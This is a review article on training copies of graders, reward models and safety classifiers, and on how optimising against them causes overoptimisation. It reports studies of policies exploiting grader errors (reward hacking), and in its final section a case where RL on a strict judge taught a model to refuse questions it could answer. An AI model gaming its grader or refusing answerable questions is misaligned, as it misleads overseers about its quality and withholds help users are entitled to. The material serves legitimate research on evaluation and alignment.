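How often a copy agrees with the grader depends on the distribution of inputs, and selecting outputs with the copy changes that distribution. Suppose the grader passes 0.1% of a policy's outputs, and the copy accepts all of these but also wrongly accepts another 1% of outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, the copy accepts 100 rightly and 1,000 wrongly. It agrees with the grader on 99% of all the outputs, but on only about 9% of the ones it accepts.

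The average figure does not show this. A copy that rejected everything would agree with the grader on 99.9% of outputs, more often than the useful copy does. For nine in ten of its accepted outputs to be right, the useful copy could wrongly accept only 11 in every 100,000 outputs, so it would have to agree with the grader on 99.989% of them.

Best-of-n selection makes any output at most n times as likely as before, so it can multiply the rate of disagreement by at most n. If a copy disagrees with the grader on 1% of ordinary outputs, it disagrees on at most 10% of the selected outputs when n is 10. When n is 100 or more, this bound is at least 100%, so it no longer limits the disagreement rate.

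Agreement across prompts can also mislead. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Landesberg of best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts. In that study, the overall correlation between a judge's scores and the labels badly overstated how useful the judge was for choosing among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts get better responses than others, and a judge that gives higher scores to responses to those prompts can correlate well with the labels overall, even if it can't rank the four responses to a single prompt.

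To distinguish this problem from a failure to learn the rule, a developer can measure agreement first on fresh outputs of the original policy and then on outputs that selection has favoured. The copies trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons would fail the first test, because they had learned almost nothing about the gold model's preferences. The copy in the 1% example passes the first test and fails the second, although its rule is the same in both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says that a reward model should predict existing labels well and remain reliable on the kinds of output that optimisation will favour.

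### More comparisons and richer labels

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied that question in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and copies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the copies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each copy, they then looked for the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts.

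The peak gain closely followed a + b√(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest copy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a formula based on ln M and 80.3% for one based on √M. Statistical tests supported √(ln M) over ln M only for the two larger copies. The trend persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

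Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a simple model in which the gold scores of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about the others. If a share p of all responses suits a given prompt, the learner can at best pick the top one of about 2pM. For a KL budget of K, the expected gain is therefore at most

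σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

If every response suits every prompt and K is large, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a 37% increase for 500 times as many labels. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with ln(pM). K then rises by 0.7 nats each time the data doubles, which in best-of-n selection means doubling n.

The good fit does not confirm this explanation. In the model, comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, but a trained copy is useful only because it can generalise to new responses. The experiment also used gold scores to find each peak, and a developer without enough verdicts would have to guess where it is.

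Comparisons can also be more informative. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with three billion parameters on the judgments of larger language models. A student trained only on GPT-4o's choices between ordinary pairs of responses scored 70.3% on RewardBench, a test of preferences between responses, while GPT-4o scored 82.4%. The hard pairs of another test, RM-Bench, set a plain correct answer against a more elaborately styled wrong one. The student chose the correct answer in only 13.6% of these pairs, far below the 50% expected by chance, so it had evidently learned to prefer style. GPT-4o chose correctly in 48.2% of them.

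Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4o correct each rejected response with as few edits as possible, so that the two versions differed only in what made one better. Comparing such a pair resembles a membership query that changes a single feature. GPT-4o also scored both versions, and the student learned to match the difference between the scores. Another part of the training preserved the student's general language ability. Together these changes raised the student's accuracy to 79.5% on RewardBench and 32.2% on the hard pairs. The study doesn't show how much each change contributed, and the student's agreement with GPT-4o could have changed differently from its accuracy.

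If the teacher reasons before scoring, the student can skip the reasoning. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes a student that learns to predict the teacher's final distribution over scores directly from the input. The student stays fast, but it lacks the extra computation that written reasoning provides.

### Ensembles of copies

If several copies make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this idea with a seven-billion-parameter gold model and groups of five copies. The copies in a group started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same comparisons, differing only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

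They compared three ways of combining the five scores. Suppose four copies give one response a 3 and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give a second response a 1.

| Combined score | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1 |
| Lowest score | −2 | 1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0 | 1 |

Only the mean favours the first response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula,

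−c · ln(average of e^(−r/c)),

where r stands for the copies' scores and c sets the degree of caution. A very large c gives the mean, a c close to zero gives the lowest score, and a two-term approximation gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation under either of the cautious rules when they used copies of 44 million parameters and best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500. Taking the mean still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with a typical single copy.

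In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and stopped it when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. Stopping it with a single copy required a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced performance. Groups of four copies did about as well as groups of five.

Afrin and Shihab explain why adding copies has a limit. Let each copy's error be the sum of a part that all J copies share and an independent part of its own. The variance of the mean score's error is then

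Var(shared) + Var(own)/J,

while the expected disagreement among the copies, measured by the variance of their scores, is Var(own) · (J − 1)/J. If both parts have variance 0.5, five copies reduce the error variance from 1 to 0.6, and no number of copies can bring it below 0.5.

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate favors candidates whose scores are inflated by the remaining error. Afrin and Shihab prove that if errors have bell-curve tails and variance v, the winner of n candidates has an expected score at most √(2v ln n) above its true quality, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. At n = 1,000, using five copies lowers this bound only from 3.7 to 2.9.

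The error that all the copies share can't be identified from their scores. Each score is the response's true quality plus that copy's error, so adding any amount to the quality and subtracting it from every error leaves the scores unchanged. The cautious rules penalise disagreement, so they have no effect on a mistake that all the copies make. Afrin and Shihab cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training, though some failures were common to every member. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that use fewer computing resources, such as several scoring layers on one network, sets of adapters, and a single model with averaged weights. Copies that share most of a network are likely to make the same errors.

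### Going back to the grader

Only new verdicts from the grader can reveal a shared error, and the outputs most likely to be selected are a good place to look for one. In the 1% example, about ten of 1,000 random outputs are bad ones that the copy accepts, compared with about 909 of 1,000 accepted outputs. The developer can retrain the copy on the new verdicts or keep the grader as a final check. As a final check, the grader would examine 11 outputs for each good one it finds, instead of 1,000.

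In iterated training, the developer repeatedly collects verdicts on the current policy's outputs, retrains the copy and optimises the policy again. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay constant, the final gold score is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Using four rounds instead of one adds 1.39βd to the result, and another four add only 0.69βd. The losses from selecting for noise, which affect α, remain.

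Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting value once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive with every method of reusing data that they compared. Training each new copy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained. The researchers also compared whole distributions of scores and found mismatches between the copy and the gold model that the averages did not show.

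Restarting from the original policy in every round was most reliable, because policies that had already overoptimised were hard to recover. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last, so it can apply only if every round stops before the gold score declines.

Fresh labels are harder to use well when errors are very rare. In Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a system that predicts a person's answers to 100,000 questions a day, while the person has time to answer only one. If any prediction is unacceptable, the day goes badly. The problem is to choose which question the person answers so that few days go badly.

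Christiano assumes that an acceptable predictor exists and that, over any sequence of labelled questions, the system's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 10 bits. On a bad day, the system's expected excess loss over all 100,000 questions is at least one bit, but a randomly chosen question reveals on average only 1/100,000 of that. Using up the 10 bits can therefore take a million bad days (100,000 × 10), or more than 2,700 years.

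Christiano doubts that any method can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. Ten bits are enough to single out one of 1,024 equally likely models, but if each model makes one prediction that the others don't, a label may rule out only one model. A standard method limits bad days to about 1,000 if the system keeps an explicit list of weighted hypotheses, with at least a thousandth of the weight on good ones. Each day the system asks the person the question on which the hypotheses disagree most.

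A neural network has no such list, so both the copy and the grader are opaque. The system could look for questions that it will answer badly, but a large error may only mean that the person is unpredictable on that question, in which case the system learns little from the label. The useful questions are those on which an acceptable predictor would do much better, and Christiano knew of no way to identify them without access to the set of models under consideration. He left open whether a solution exists.

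Instead of the list, the developer can use an ensemble of copies and send the grader the outputs on which they disagree. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which this way of choosing what to label for language reward models did no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that every copy makes, so the developer still has to send the grader some outputs on which the copies agree.

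## A safety classifier trained on a larger classifier's verdicts

Several research projects in 2024 released safety classifiers trained to copy a larger model's verdicts. HarmBench, which tests whether language models refuse harmful requests, trained a 13-billion-parameter classifier on GPT-4's verdicts. StrongREJECT, which scores how far a model's answer helps with a forbidden request, trained a two-billion-parameter model on the scores of a larger one that followed a written rubric. GPT-4 also labelled much of the training data for WildGuard, a moderation model with seven billion parameters.

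In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (August 2026), da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues trained small classifiers on labels produced by Llama Guard 3 8B. All ten authors list an affiliation with Quickium Technology, a Brazilian company with a classifier in production, so the company has a commercial interest in the results.

### Six students of Llama Guard

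The team collected 24 public datasets and reserved five for testing. The other 19 supplied about 97,000 training prompts, which Llama Guard labelled in just under eight hours. The team mapped Llama Guard's hazard codes to seven categories: physical harm, hate and defamation, sexual content, self-harm, sensitive information, harmful advice, and illicit acts such as fraud. A prompt in none of these categories counts as safe.

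Six student models learned from the labels. The simplest was a logistic regression on short sequences of words and characters. TextCNN and BiLSTM, two small networks with about four million parameters each, started from random weights. MiniLM (22 million parameters) and DistilBERT (66 million) were pretrained encoders, which read a text and classify it in one pass. The largest was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters that writes its verdict as text.

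Safe prompts made up 67.9% of the data, and only about 1,300 prompts had the self-harm label. A student that never predicted self-harm would still match the teacher on that category for almost 99% of prompts. To prevent this, the team gave positive labels a higher weight w when training the neural students, equal to the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, up to a maximum of 12. For self-harm in the full data, w is about √(95,700/1,300), or 8.6.

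Suppose that, from everything a student can detect in a prompt, the probability of a self-harm label is p. The weighted loss is lowest when the student outputs

wp/(wp + 1 − p),

which passes the threshold of 0.5 once p exceeds 1/(1 + w), or about 10%. For the highest possible agreement with the teacher, the student should flag the prompt only when p exceeds 50%. The weighting therefore gives up some agreement in order to catch more of the rare categories.

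When the team trained TextCNN without the weights, its F1 score (explained below) for self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196. False alarms also fell, from 16.7% of harmless prompts to 9.0%, because TextCNN flagged fewer prompts of every kind. No other training choice the team tested had a clear effect. Adding 22,000 prompts from datasets that forbid commercial use changed TextCNN's average score by only 0.005, in a single training run.

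The team also corrected the teacher's labels where they were plainly wrong. For example, it added the sensitive-information label to 1,711 synthetic prompts that contained personal data. The students were therefore trained on a corrected version of Llama Guard's verdicts.

### Results on a separate benchmark

The benchmark has 6,361 prompts, whose labels come from the original datasets, not from Llama Guard. It includes 3,000 adversarial prompts, 600 harmless prompts, and 1,176 plainly worded harmful prompts from AILuminate, a public safety standard. The team used the remaining 1,585 for development.

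For each category, precision is the share of flagged prompts that belong to it, and recall is the share of the category's prompts that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives F1 averaged over the seven categories, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | F1, plain prompts | F1, adversarial prompts | False alarms on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) |
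| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) |
| DistilBERT | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) |
| MiniLM | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7% (17.5–23.8) |
| Logistic regression | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) |
| TextCNN | 0.451 (0.420–0.479) | 0.502 (0.475–0.526) | 20.8% (17.7–24.5) |
| BiLSTM | 0.439 (0.409–0.468) | 0.477 (0.452–0.502) | 20.3% (17.2–24.0) |

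On adversarial prompts, Qwen, DistilBERT and MiniLM perform about as well as the teacher, with intervals that overlap the teacher's. The other three students do worse. On plain prompts the teacher scores highest, but only TextCNN and BiLSTM score clearly lower.

Qwen raised false alarms on 23 of 600 prompts and its teacher on 29, but the intervals overlap. The abstract emphasises this difference, and the paper's conclusion claims that the intervals support it. They support an advantage only over a smaller version of Llama Guard, which had a false-alarm rate of 11.5%. The harmless prompts also came from datasets that supplied training data, which may have helped the students.

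Choosing the right category is harder than deciding whether to block a prompt. If a prompt in any category counts as blocked, the teacher stopped 73.6% of the harmful prompts, Qwen 70.8% and DistilBERT 77.1%. DistilBERT took about 24 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor, while a compressed version of Qwen took 128. Compression lowered Qwen's score on plain prompts from 0.503 to 0.467.

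### The missing agreement figure

All these results measure accuracy against the benchmark's labels. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues never report how often a student gives the same verdict as Llama Guard, although they trained the students to reproduce its labels.

Based on the published counts, Qwen and the teacher could agree on whether to block anywhere from 49% to 97% of the benchmark's prompts. Qwen let through 1,683 harmful prompts and the teacher let through 1,520. Agreement would be 97% if Qwen missed every harmful prompt the teacher missed, and the teacher raised every false alarm Qwen raised. It would be 49% if the two models never made the same mistake. Two unrelated classifiers with these error rates would agree on about 63%. The team stored each model's predictions for every prompt, so it could find the true figure by counting matches.

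That count would also clarify the result on false alarms. If Qwen's 23 were all among the teacher's 29, the teacher's six extra false alarms would be fairly good evidence of a real difference, since a split that one-sided would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If the two sets had no prompts in common, a split of 29 to 23 would be very weak evidence of one. Each harmless prompt that the teacher blocks and Qwen passes raises Qwen's accuracy but lowers its agreement with the teacher.

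Some disagreement was probably unavoidable because the team limited Qwen to 128 tokens per prompt, while Llama Guard read up to 512. On prompts longer than 128 tokens, Qwen lacked text that might have determined Llama Guard's verdict.

### The harmful-advice category

Every model did badly on harmful advice. On the full benchmark, the teacher and a student with four million parameters both had recall of about 14% and F1 of about 0.20. The models usually labelled these prompts safe, or labelled them "illicit acts" because of the act under discussion.

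Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute the failures to the category's definition, reasoning that a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause when models of such different sizes and designs all fail. The category covers bad medical, legal and financial advice, and any other harm presented as advice. They argue that the second part is hard to distinguish from both harmless advice and instructions for a crime. They propose keeping only the first part and classifying advice on committing an act under the category for that act.

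The shared failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the students learned from the teacher's labels. A perfect copy of Llama Guard would have the same F1 on this category, whatever caused Llama Guard's errors. To test whether the students fail because they copied those errors, the team could train a small student on human labels for harmful advice and see whether it also fails.

The labelling procedure suggests a more specific cause. Llama Guard labelled examples with its own hazard codes, and only its code for specialised advice corresponds to this category. The students therefore saw few, if any, examples of the wider definition labelled as the benchmark expects. On the AILuminate prompts, which use the narrower definition, the teacher's F1 is 0.416, about twice its score on the full benchmark. The comparison is rough, since F1 also depends on how common a category is, and AILuminate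 supplies only 76 prompts in this category. Even with the narrower definition, the teacher does far worse on this category than on physical harm, where its F1 is 0.775.

Other evidence also suggests that advice is hard for graders to judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge replies to two groups of prompts, one involving regulated advice and automated decisions and the other involving violence, self-harm and similar subjects. The researchers then translated each exchange into five languages and checked whether the safety verdicts changed.

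The measure of consistency was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For the five judges with a defined alpha in both groups, it was between 0.09 and 0.58 on advice and between 0.37 and 0.80 on violence. The sixth judge gave the same verdict on every advice reply, so its alpha on advice was undefined. Raw agreement can hide low consistency. One judge's verdicts on advice matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because nearly all of those verdicts were the same.

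Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice replies unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges mostly disagreed. Haiku's verdicts follow a coherent policy that a copy could learn, but a copy of another judge would learn a different one. A developer can test whether a definition allows both policies by asking several people to apply it independently. If they agree with one another but not with the teacher, the teacher is at fault, and if they also disagree with one another, the definition needs revising.

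### A copied judge at LinkedIn

LinkedIn has published figures for a student model's agreement with both its teacher and people. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that grades search results for relevance from 0 to 4. The teacher was OpenAI's o3 model, which followed a written policy. The team calibrated it against a few hundred expert-graded examples, then used its verdicts on 312,000 examples to train a student with eight billion parameters.

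The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If two graders each pass 90% of items, they agree on 82% by chance. Actual agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of 0.5. LinkedIn used a weighted kappa, in which a difference of one grade counts a quarter as much as a difference of four.

| Comparison | Job search | People search |
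|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Teacher and human experts | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Student and human experts | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Student and teacher | not given | 0.81 |

In people search, the student agrees with its teacher more than with the experts, as expected of a copy. Over successive versions, the student's agreement with the experts rose from 0.543 to 0.735. Le and colleagues attribute the increase to adding examples of uncommon grades, training all the student's weights instead of a small adapter, and using a better teacher.

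The teacher costs 92 times as much to run as the student, and human grading costs at least 154 times as much. The student is cheap enough for LinkedIn to grade tens of millions of results a day. Its engineers then trained an even smaller model on the student's verdicts for the live search system. That model's kappa with the student is 0.767, and it can inherit errors from both earlier models.

During calibration, the team also changed the human grades it measured the teacher against. In people search, kappa between the teacher and the experts rose from 0.67 to 0.71 after the team reviewed cases where they disagreed and corrected some of the human grades. Often the teacher had found evidence in a long profile or job posting that a person had missed. The corrections may well be right, but part of the improvement came from the new labels.

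### Verdicts that change on a rerun

Some of a grader's inconsistency is noise, meaning that the verdict changes even when the input and instructions stay the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. In five identical passes over a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. Every change occurred where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. A language-model judge called Luna was less stable, giving the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items.

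Other judges vary much more. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each judge three times and found an alpha of 0.265 for Llama 3.1 on open-ended chat, compared with nearly 0.8 for Qwen 3 on checking summaries. These models are older, but the gap between tasks suggests that a developer should measure noise on its own task.

A majority vote over repeated runs reduces the noise in the labels, but it can take many runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the majority needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. Jev's results suggest that graders that output a probability could need fewer runs if only the cases near the threshold are repeated.

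Judges can also contradict themselves across different questions. Wang, Song and colleagues (*TrustJudge*, 2025) had Llama-3.1-70B score responses from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The two methods conflicted in 23.32% of pairs, including pairs with equal scores where the judge still chose a winner. Sometimes the comparisons formed a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A reward model that gives each response a single score must get at least one of those three choices wrong, even if the judge makes the same choices on every run. A copy that reads both responses together doesn't have this limit.

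### Changes of wording and model

A grader's verdicts may depend on the wording of its instructions as well as their meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tested this with safety policies that human annotators had certified as equivalent. Some versions changed the sentence structure, some replaced words with synonyms, and others moved the exceptions to the front. These changes reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the share that changed on identical reruns. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one reversed 32% to 71%, nearly always from unsafe to safe.

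*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used the same Llama-3.1-8B judge with three versions of a prompt to label about 2.46 million outputs. The judge gave the same label under all three versions for 75.1% of the outputs.

If a grader's instructions are fixed, its sensitivity to their wording is part of the rule being copied, and the copy can learn it however little sense it makes. This sensitivity becomes a problem when the instructions change. Suppose half of a company's verdicts come from one wording and half from another, the two wordings lead to different verdicts on 9% of messages, and the company didn't record which wording it used. The best possible copy then agrees with the recorded verdicts on only 95.5% of messages. If the developer records the wording and gives it to the copy as an input, the limit returns to 100%, apart from noise.

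Different models also apply the same instructions differently. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Creed*, had DeepSeek v3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 4,408 responses to harmful requests as refusing, complying or borderline. The two models used the same rubric, with random sampling off, and agreed on 83.8% of the responses. In the most common disagreement, DeepSeek labeled a response a refusal and Sonnet labeled it compliance. This one-sided pattern suggests that the models differ in strictness, and a copy of either judge could learn how strict that judge is.

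A grader can depart consistently from its instructions. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, found that language-model judges overrated the harmfulness of replies that agreed to a harmful request but gave no useful content, even when the judges' instructions said to treat such replies as harmless. A model trained on enough of these verdicts could learn to predict them, but an auditor who read only the instructions would get them wrong.

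### Clear and ambiguous items

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judges, made by combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 difficult questions as right or wrong, and could see the correct answers.

All 60 agreed on 429 items, and at least 90% agreed on another 124. The researchers classed the other 47 as ambiguous and settled them by hand. The table shows how often a verdict changed when only one part of the design changed.

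| Change | All 600 items | 124 near-unanimous items | 47 ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail in the prompt | 2.5% | 5.4% | 17.5% |
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 4.8% | 13.5% |
| Model | 4.1% | 6.2% | 36.5% |

The ambiguous items make up 8% of the set but account for about 69% of the verdicts that changed with the model. A copy could therefore agree with its grader on well over 90% of items and still be unreliable on nearly all the cases anyone would dispute. To detect this, a developer should report agreement on disputed items separately.

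However, part of the contrast follows from the definitions. The researchers called an item ambiguous because the judges disagreed about it, so these items were bound to have high rates of change. The row for reasoning effort gives a rough estimate of the noise, because it includes changes that a rerun would have produced. The model row is much higher than that on ambiguous items, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the differences between models there.

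Those differences are partly systematic. On the near-unanimous items, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, and two judges with that accuracy and opposite kinds of error would agree on only 93% of items. A developer who replaced one with the other would see the same accuracy but a different pattern of verdicts.

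The safety study with reworded policies avoids the circular definition by using human labels. Its main benchmark includes a strict and a lenient human verdict on each case, and the researchers called a case ambiguous if the two differed. They sampled 150 clear cases and 150 ambiguous ones. Under equivalent policies, 18% to 43% of verdict changes were on clear cases, depending on the judge. Only about a tenth of the full benchmark is ambiguous, so clear cases would account for a larger share of the changes in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge in the study, changed its verdicts no more often under equivalent policies than on reruns, but 31% of its changes were still on clear cases.

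### Rubrics with more than one reading

Graders can disagree consistently because their rubric doesn't decide the case. Suppose a rubric asks for accuracy and courtesy but doesn't rank them, and one reply is accurate but rude while another is courteous but wrong. The first reply wins if accuracy gets more than half the weight, and the second wins if it gets less. Both weightings fit the rubric, so better reasoning can't settle which one to use. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that a judge can agree with a human evaluator here even though the rubric supports neither choice.

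A clear definition can leave the same kind of gap. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a policy that defines harmful content but doesn't specify how harmful a post must be before a moderator removes it. Any grader that has to answer yes or no must then set that threshold.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found a clear example in essays for the Thai bar exam. Three human examiners and three language models all noticed that a candidate had left out a particular citation, but the marking rules didn't settle how many marks to deduct. On three disputed marks of this kind, one examiner was always strict, the other two generous, and the models in between. The same division appeared in a larger group of 29 raters.

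Differences in interpretation between graders are easy to mistake for noise when only the combined results are available. A copy trained on one grader's verdicts could learn that grader's interpretation. If the developer pools all the verdicts without recording who gave them, the copy can at best learn the most common interpretation, and more verdicts won't raise its agreement with graders who hold a different one. Rerunning each grader helps to distinguish noise from differences in interpretation, because only noise changes a grader's own verdicts between runs.

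Evaluators face a related problem when they choose which judge to trust or copy. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studied items for which more than one rating is defensible. Common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed several correct ratings.

LinkedIn's team dealt with unclear rules by revising its policy. When agreement between experts was low, the team decided whether an expert had misapplied the policy or the policy needed a new rule. In people search, clearer rules about personal names raised kappa between the teacher and the experts from 0.71 to 0.73. Standard scoring for profiles that don't belong to a person later raised it from 0.75 to 0.77. A revision can make earlier verdicts wrong under the new policy, so LinkedIn numbers each version. Anyone training a copy needs to know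 which version produced each label.

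## Language models trained by reinforcement on a judge's verdicts

The small safety classifiers learned to output Llama Guard's verdicts, whereas a model trained by reinforcement on a judge's verdicts learns to write answers that the judge accepts. Anything it learns about the judge therefore shows only in how it answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured how much of a grader's behaviour carries over to questions the model never trained on. They used the same task and student models to compare graders whose mistakes follow a pattern with graders whose mistakes don't.

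### Answering or saying "I don't know"

The student receives a short factual question, such as "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?", and either answers it or replies "I don't know". The reward for an answer is 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if it doesn't, while the reward for "I don't know" is 0.5. If the grader accepts an answer with probability p, the average reward for giving it is p, which is higher than the reward for "I don't know" only when p is above one half. If the student has learned to maximise its reward, its decision to answer therefore predicts the grader's verdict.

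The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each run, Yue and Vance trained one student for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three public collections (TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-open), then tested it on about 750 others. A KL penalty kept the student close to its original behaviour. There were 814 runs, 417 with Qwen and 397 with Llama.

Some runs used an answer key as the grader, and others used one of five language-model judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters. The judges see the question and the answer but no reference answer. Each judge gives a probability that the answer is correct, and a threshold turns this into a verdict. With the Qwen3.5-9B judge at the default threshold of 0.5, students learned to answer nearly every question, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. The table shows this judge's verdicts on the untrained Llama student's answers to PopQA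 questions.

| Threshold | Answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 80% | 13% | 49% |
| 0.798 | 64% | 26% | 18% |
| 0.940 | 49% | 42% | 6% |
| 0.982 | 37% | 56% | 2% |

At the second threshold, the judge accepts about as many answers as the answer key does. At the strictest setting, it accepts only 37% of Llama's answers. Llama was right 83% of the time, so any grader this strict must reject more than half of the right answers. The judge determines which right answers are rejected.

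### Wrong answers accepted at random

A hash function turns a text into a number that looks random but never changes for that text. Yue and Vance used one to build a grader that accepts right answers. The grader also accepts a wrong answer whenever the hash of the question and answer falls in a fixed 35% of values, so its mistakes are consistent but arbitrary.

After the students were trained, this grader accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers to training questions and 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The students had memorised individual answers, much as image classifiers memorise random labels. Yue and Vance looked at wrong answers that an untrained student had given in two to seven of 32 samples. Such an answer became the student's final answer in 26.0% of cases for Qwen and 20.7% for Llama when the grader rewarded it, and in 0.5% of cases when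 the grader did not.

Student models trained on a real judge's verdicts mostly learned particular wrong answers that the judge accepted. On training questions, judges accepted their own students' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. A developer who looked only at training questions would wrongly conclude that the students had learned a general way to exploit their judges.

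### Twelve verdicts about former states

Strict judges also reject right answers, and these mistakes are less arbitrary. The PopQA training set has 17 questions about capitals of former states, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training. At its strictest threshold, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those correct answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96, below the threshold of 0.982.

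Yue and Vance then wrote new questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 of the others. After training with this judge, it refused to name 98% of those 187 capitals and 1% of the 65. It said "I don't know" when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire, a question it had answered correctly in all 32 samples before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so training had left most of its knowledge intact.

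This result alone doesn't show that the eleven rejections were the cause, since any strict grader might make a student cautious about less familiar places. Yue and Vance therefore replaced the Mistral judge with a grader that reproduced its rejections on the training questions from a stored list. They set the grader's verdicts on the twelve former-state answers by hand and kept the rest of the grader the same.

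| Right answers rejected, out of twelve | New former-state capitals refused by Llama | New former-state capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and the two Llama runs behind the 31% gave 9% and 54%. This grader was also so strict that students refused more than 60% of ordinary test questions, which probably explains the refusals in the first row. A more lenient version gives a cleaner comparison. With a copy of the Qwen judge's rejections at the second threshold, Llama refused 5% of the new former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Each condition had three runs, and the lowest refusal rate with the rejections (79%) was far above the highest without them (13%). Llama refused 8% of ordinary test questions when the twelve answers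 were accepted and 6% when they were rejected, so its overall refusal rate did not reveal that it had stopped answering most questions in one category.

What the model learns also depends on which questions receive the rejections. When Yue and Vance used a hash to spread the same number of rejections over the training questions, Llama refused 95% of questions about former-state capitals and 60% of those about present-day capitals. It had learned to refuse more often without learning the judge's distinction between the two.

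Yue and Vance compared these cases by dividing each kind of error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A ratio of 0 means nothing carried over, and 1 means the effect was just as strong on new questions.

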